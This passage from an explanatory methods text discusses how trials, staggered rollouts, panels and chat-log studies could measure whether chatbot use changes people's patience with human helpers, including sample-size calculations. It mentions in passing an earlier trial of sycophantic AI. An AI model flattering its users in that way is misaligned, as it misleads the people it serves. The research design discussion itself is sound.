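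The group without AI has to answer the same questions on the same days as everyone else, which the no-AI group in the three-week trial of sycophantic AI did not do. It will also be hard to keep any such group from using AI, since about half of American adults now use chatbots. Researchers could recruit people who rarely use them or pay people to stop, but either would make the participants less typical.

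Participants may also guess the purpose of the trial and give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone asked how patient she is with her friends after three weeks with a chatbot can easily work out what the study is about. Researchers can make the purpose harder to guess by asking about friends in a survey that looks unrelated, or by mixing descriptions of slow helpers with descriptions of other things, as King and colleagues often did with their vignettes. They can also rely less on self-reports, as Kirk and colleagues did by counting how many participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot.

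### How many people would a trial need?

To compare two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. For a d of 0.2, the trial needs 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.04, or about 393 people per group. Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% of the participants in their AI groups. To have 393 left after the same losses, a trial would need to start with 393 ÷ 0.843, or 467 per group.

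| Effect size | People needed per group | If 15.7% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 467 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,863 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The effects in the sycophancy trial were only around 0.2, and differences in speed or availability could easily have smaller ones. Contamination would also shrink the measured effect. If half of the group without AI used chatbots anyway, and were affected as much as the AI group, a true effect of 0.2 would look like 0.1.

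For the eight kinds of AI described above, 786 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 from each trait, because each comparison splits them into two groups of 393. Adding 393 people without AI and allowing for dropouts gives about 1,400, which is how many Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. In their trial, 15.7% of people in the AI groups dropped out, compared with 10% in the no-AI group. This could bias the comparison if most of those who left the AI groups disliked the AI.

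These calculations are for detecting a difference in overall satisfaction, which is c in the model. Detecting a change in patience, e, takes more people. If each participant experiences either a short or a long delay, researchers have to compare one difference with another, which takes about four times as many people for an effect of the same size. A trial of a single trait would then need about 3,140 people instead of 786. Having each participant rate several delays would reduce that number, because researchers could compare the same person's reactions to short and long waits.

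### Introducing AI one site at a time

Hospitals, schools and companies usually introduce AI in stages, and they can turn this into an experiment by choosing the order at random. Suppose 12 clinics adopt a chatbot, two a month. In the third month, researchers can compare the expectations of patients at the six clinics that have it with those of patients at the six that don't. A bad flu season wouldn't distort the comparison, because it would affect both groups.

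Zhang and Narayandas used random start dates to study how AI affected customer service agents. The company told each agent privately the day before and didn't publicise the different dates, so that agents would be less likely to change their behaviour because of the experiment. Researchers also need to record who still works without AI some of the time, since ignoring this at first made AI seem bad for agents' moods in general.

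With a staggered introduction, researchers can study people in ordinary life and include far more of them than most trials do. But a clinic's chatbot changes the staff's work as well as the patients' expectations. To separate the two effects, researchers could have one central team answer a standard enquiry from patients at every clinic after the same delay.

Patients at the same clinic also tend to resemble one another, so 50 patients from one clinic provide less information than 50 from different clinics. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of patients per clinic and r is how similar patients within a clinic are. With 50 patients per clinic and an r of only 0.02, the study needs almost twice as many people. Once every clinic has the chatbot, just as every chat agent had the AI by the end of Zhang and Narayandas's study, no comparison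 group remains. Measuring effects that take years to appear would therefore require some clinics to wait years for the chatbot.

### Following people for years

A long study that surveys the same people every few months could detect slow changes, such as people losing practice at being patient. The main problem is that people choose whether to use AI. Someone who turns to a chatbot because her friends already annoy her would look like someone whom AI had made impatient.

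Shi and colleagues' experiments show how much such choices can matter. Participants first said whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Of the 944 people in the main analysis, those who preferred AI rated it higher than a human listener on empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction, while those who preferred a person mostly didn't. An automatic analysis found the AI's messages equally empathic for both groups, so the difference probably came from the participants.

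A panel can reduce this problem by comparing each person's ratings with her earlier ones. If a student's ratings of the described teachers began to drop in spring and she started using AI in autumn, AI didn't start the decline. If they began to drop in winter, AI is a more plausible cause, although a stressful new course might have led her both to use AI and to lose patience. A trial can solve the problem by using Shi and colleagues' method of asking people what they would choose before randomly assigning them. Researchers could then estimate AI's effect on the most important group, the people who would use it anyway.

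Panels should also start before people use AI. That is now difficult with adults in many countries, but still possible with children or with services that haven't yet introduced AI.

### After people stop using AI

Researchers could measure how long the change lasts by asking some participants to stop using AI and having them rate the same described helpers a day, a week, a month and three months later. If standards return to normal within a day, the change matters much less than if it lasts for months. The timing would also distinguish a short-lived contrast effect from a lasting rise in people's comparison level.

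*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes to avoid in studies of this kind. One is to mistake the effects of losing a tool for a change in the person. A student who has lost her chatbot now depends on her teacher for every answer, so a slow reply holds her up more and may annoy her more, even if her standards haven't changed. Asking her to rate other people's teachers helps avoid this mistake, because she doesn't need their help.

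It is also a mistake to assume that the comparison group stays the same. Suppose former AI users rate their social lives at 5.5 out of 7 and the comparison group at 5.7. Two months later, both groups are at 5.5. The gap has closed, but the former AI users haven't recovered. The comparison group has become less satisfied, perhaps because exams have started. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a study of AI conversations meant to correct misconceptions about psychology, and found that changes in the comparison group can alter the gap in this way. Researchers therefore need to survey both groups at every follow-up.

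Some effects may last only with repeated use. In a parallel study by Kirk and colleagues, people talked to a chatbot once. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version wanted AI companionship no more than those who had talked to a cold one. After a month of regular conversations, people who had used warm versions did want it more.

### What developers could learn from chat logs

AI companies have records of far more conversations than any researcher could collect, and these can show how patient users are with the AI itself. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen and colleagues used such records to show that people were less likely to continue a ChatGPT conversation after busy servers had slowed a reply. They compared models within the same hour, so the result couldn't be due to everyone being in a hurry at certain times of day. People who did continue took longer to send their next message.

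A developer could extend this by following the same users over time. If someone waited 20 seconds for a reply in her first month but leaves after 10 seconds a year later, she has become less patient with the chatbot. The developer would have to look at what users do as well as the ratings they give, because when people vote for the better of two answers, as they did on the French website that Chen and colleagues studied, a delay that slows both answers doesn't show up in the vote.

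Chatbot logs can't show how long a user waits for her teacher's reply, or how she feels about it. A developer could count how often users complain that a friend is slow to answer, but people are more likely to mention a friend who annoys them than friends who don't. The count might also rise only because users confide in the chatbot more. A user who stops asking for help with messages to her friends may have withdrawn from them, or may no longer need the help.

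Linking logs to surveys would fill some of these gaps. OpenAI and MIT ran a 28-day trial with 981 people, and OpenAI gave Shi and colleagues access to the conversation data, which they combined with surveys taken at the start and end. Participants' preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from people towards AI, but only when their conversations had turned personal. A similar study could ask participants to rate a teacher who replies at noon, and check which kinds of conversation came before a drop in the rating. It would need users' consent, and people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't.
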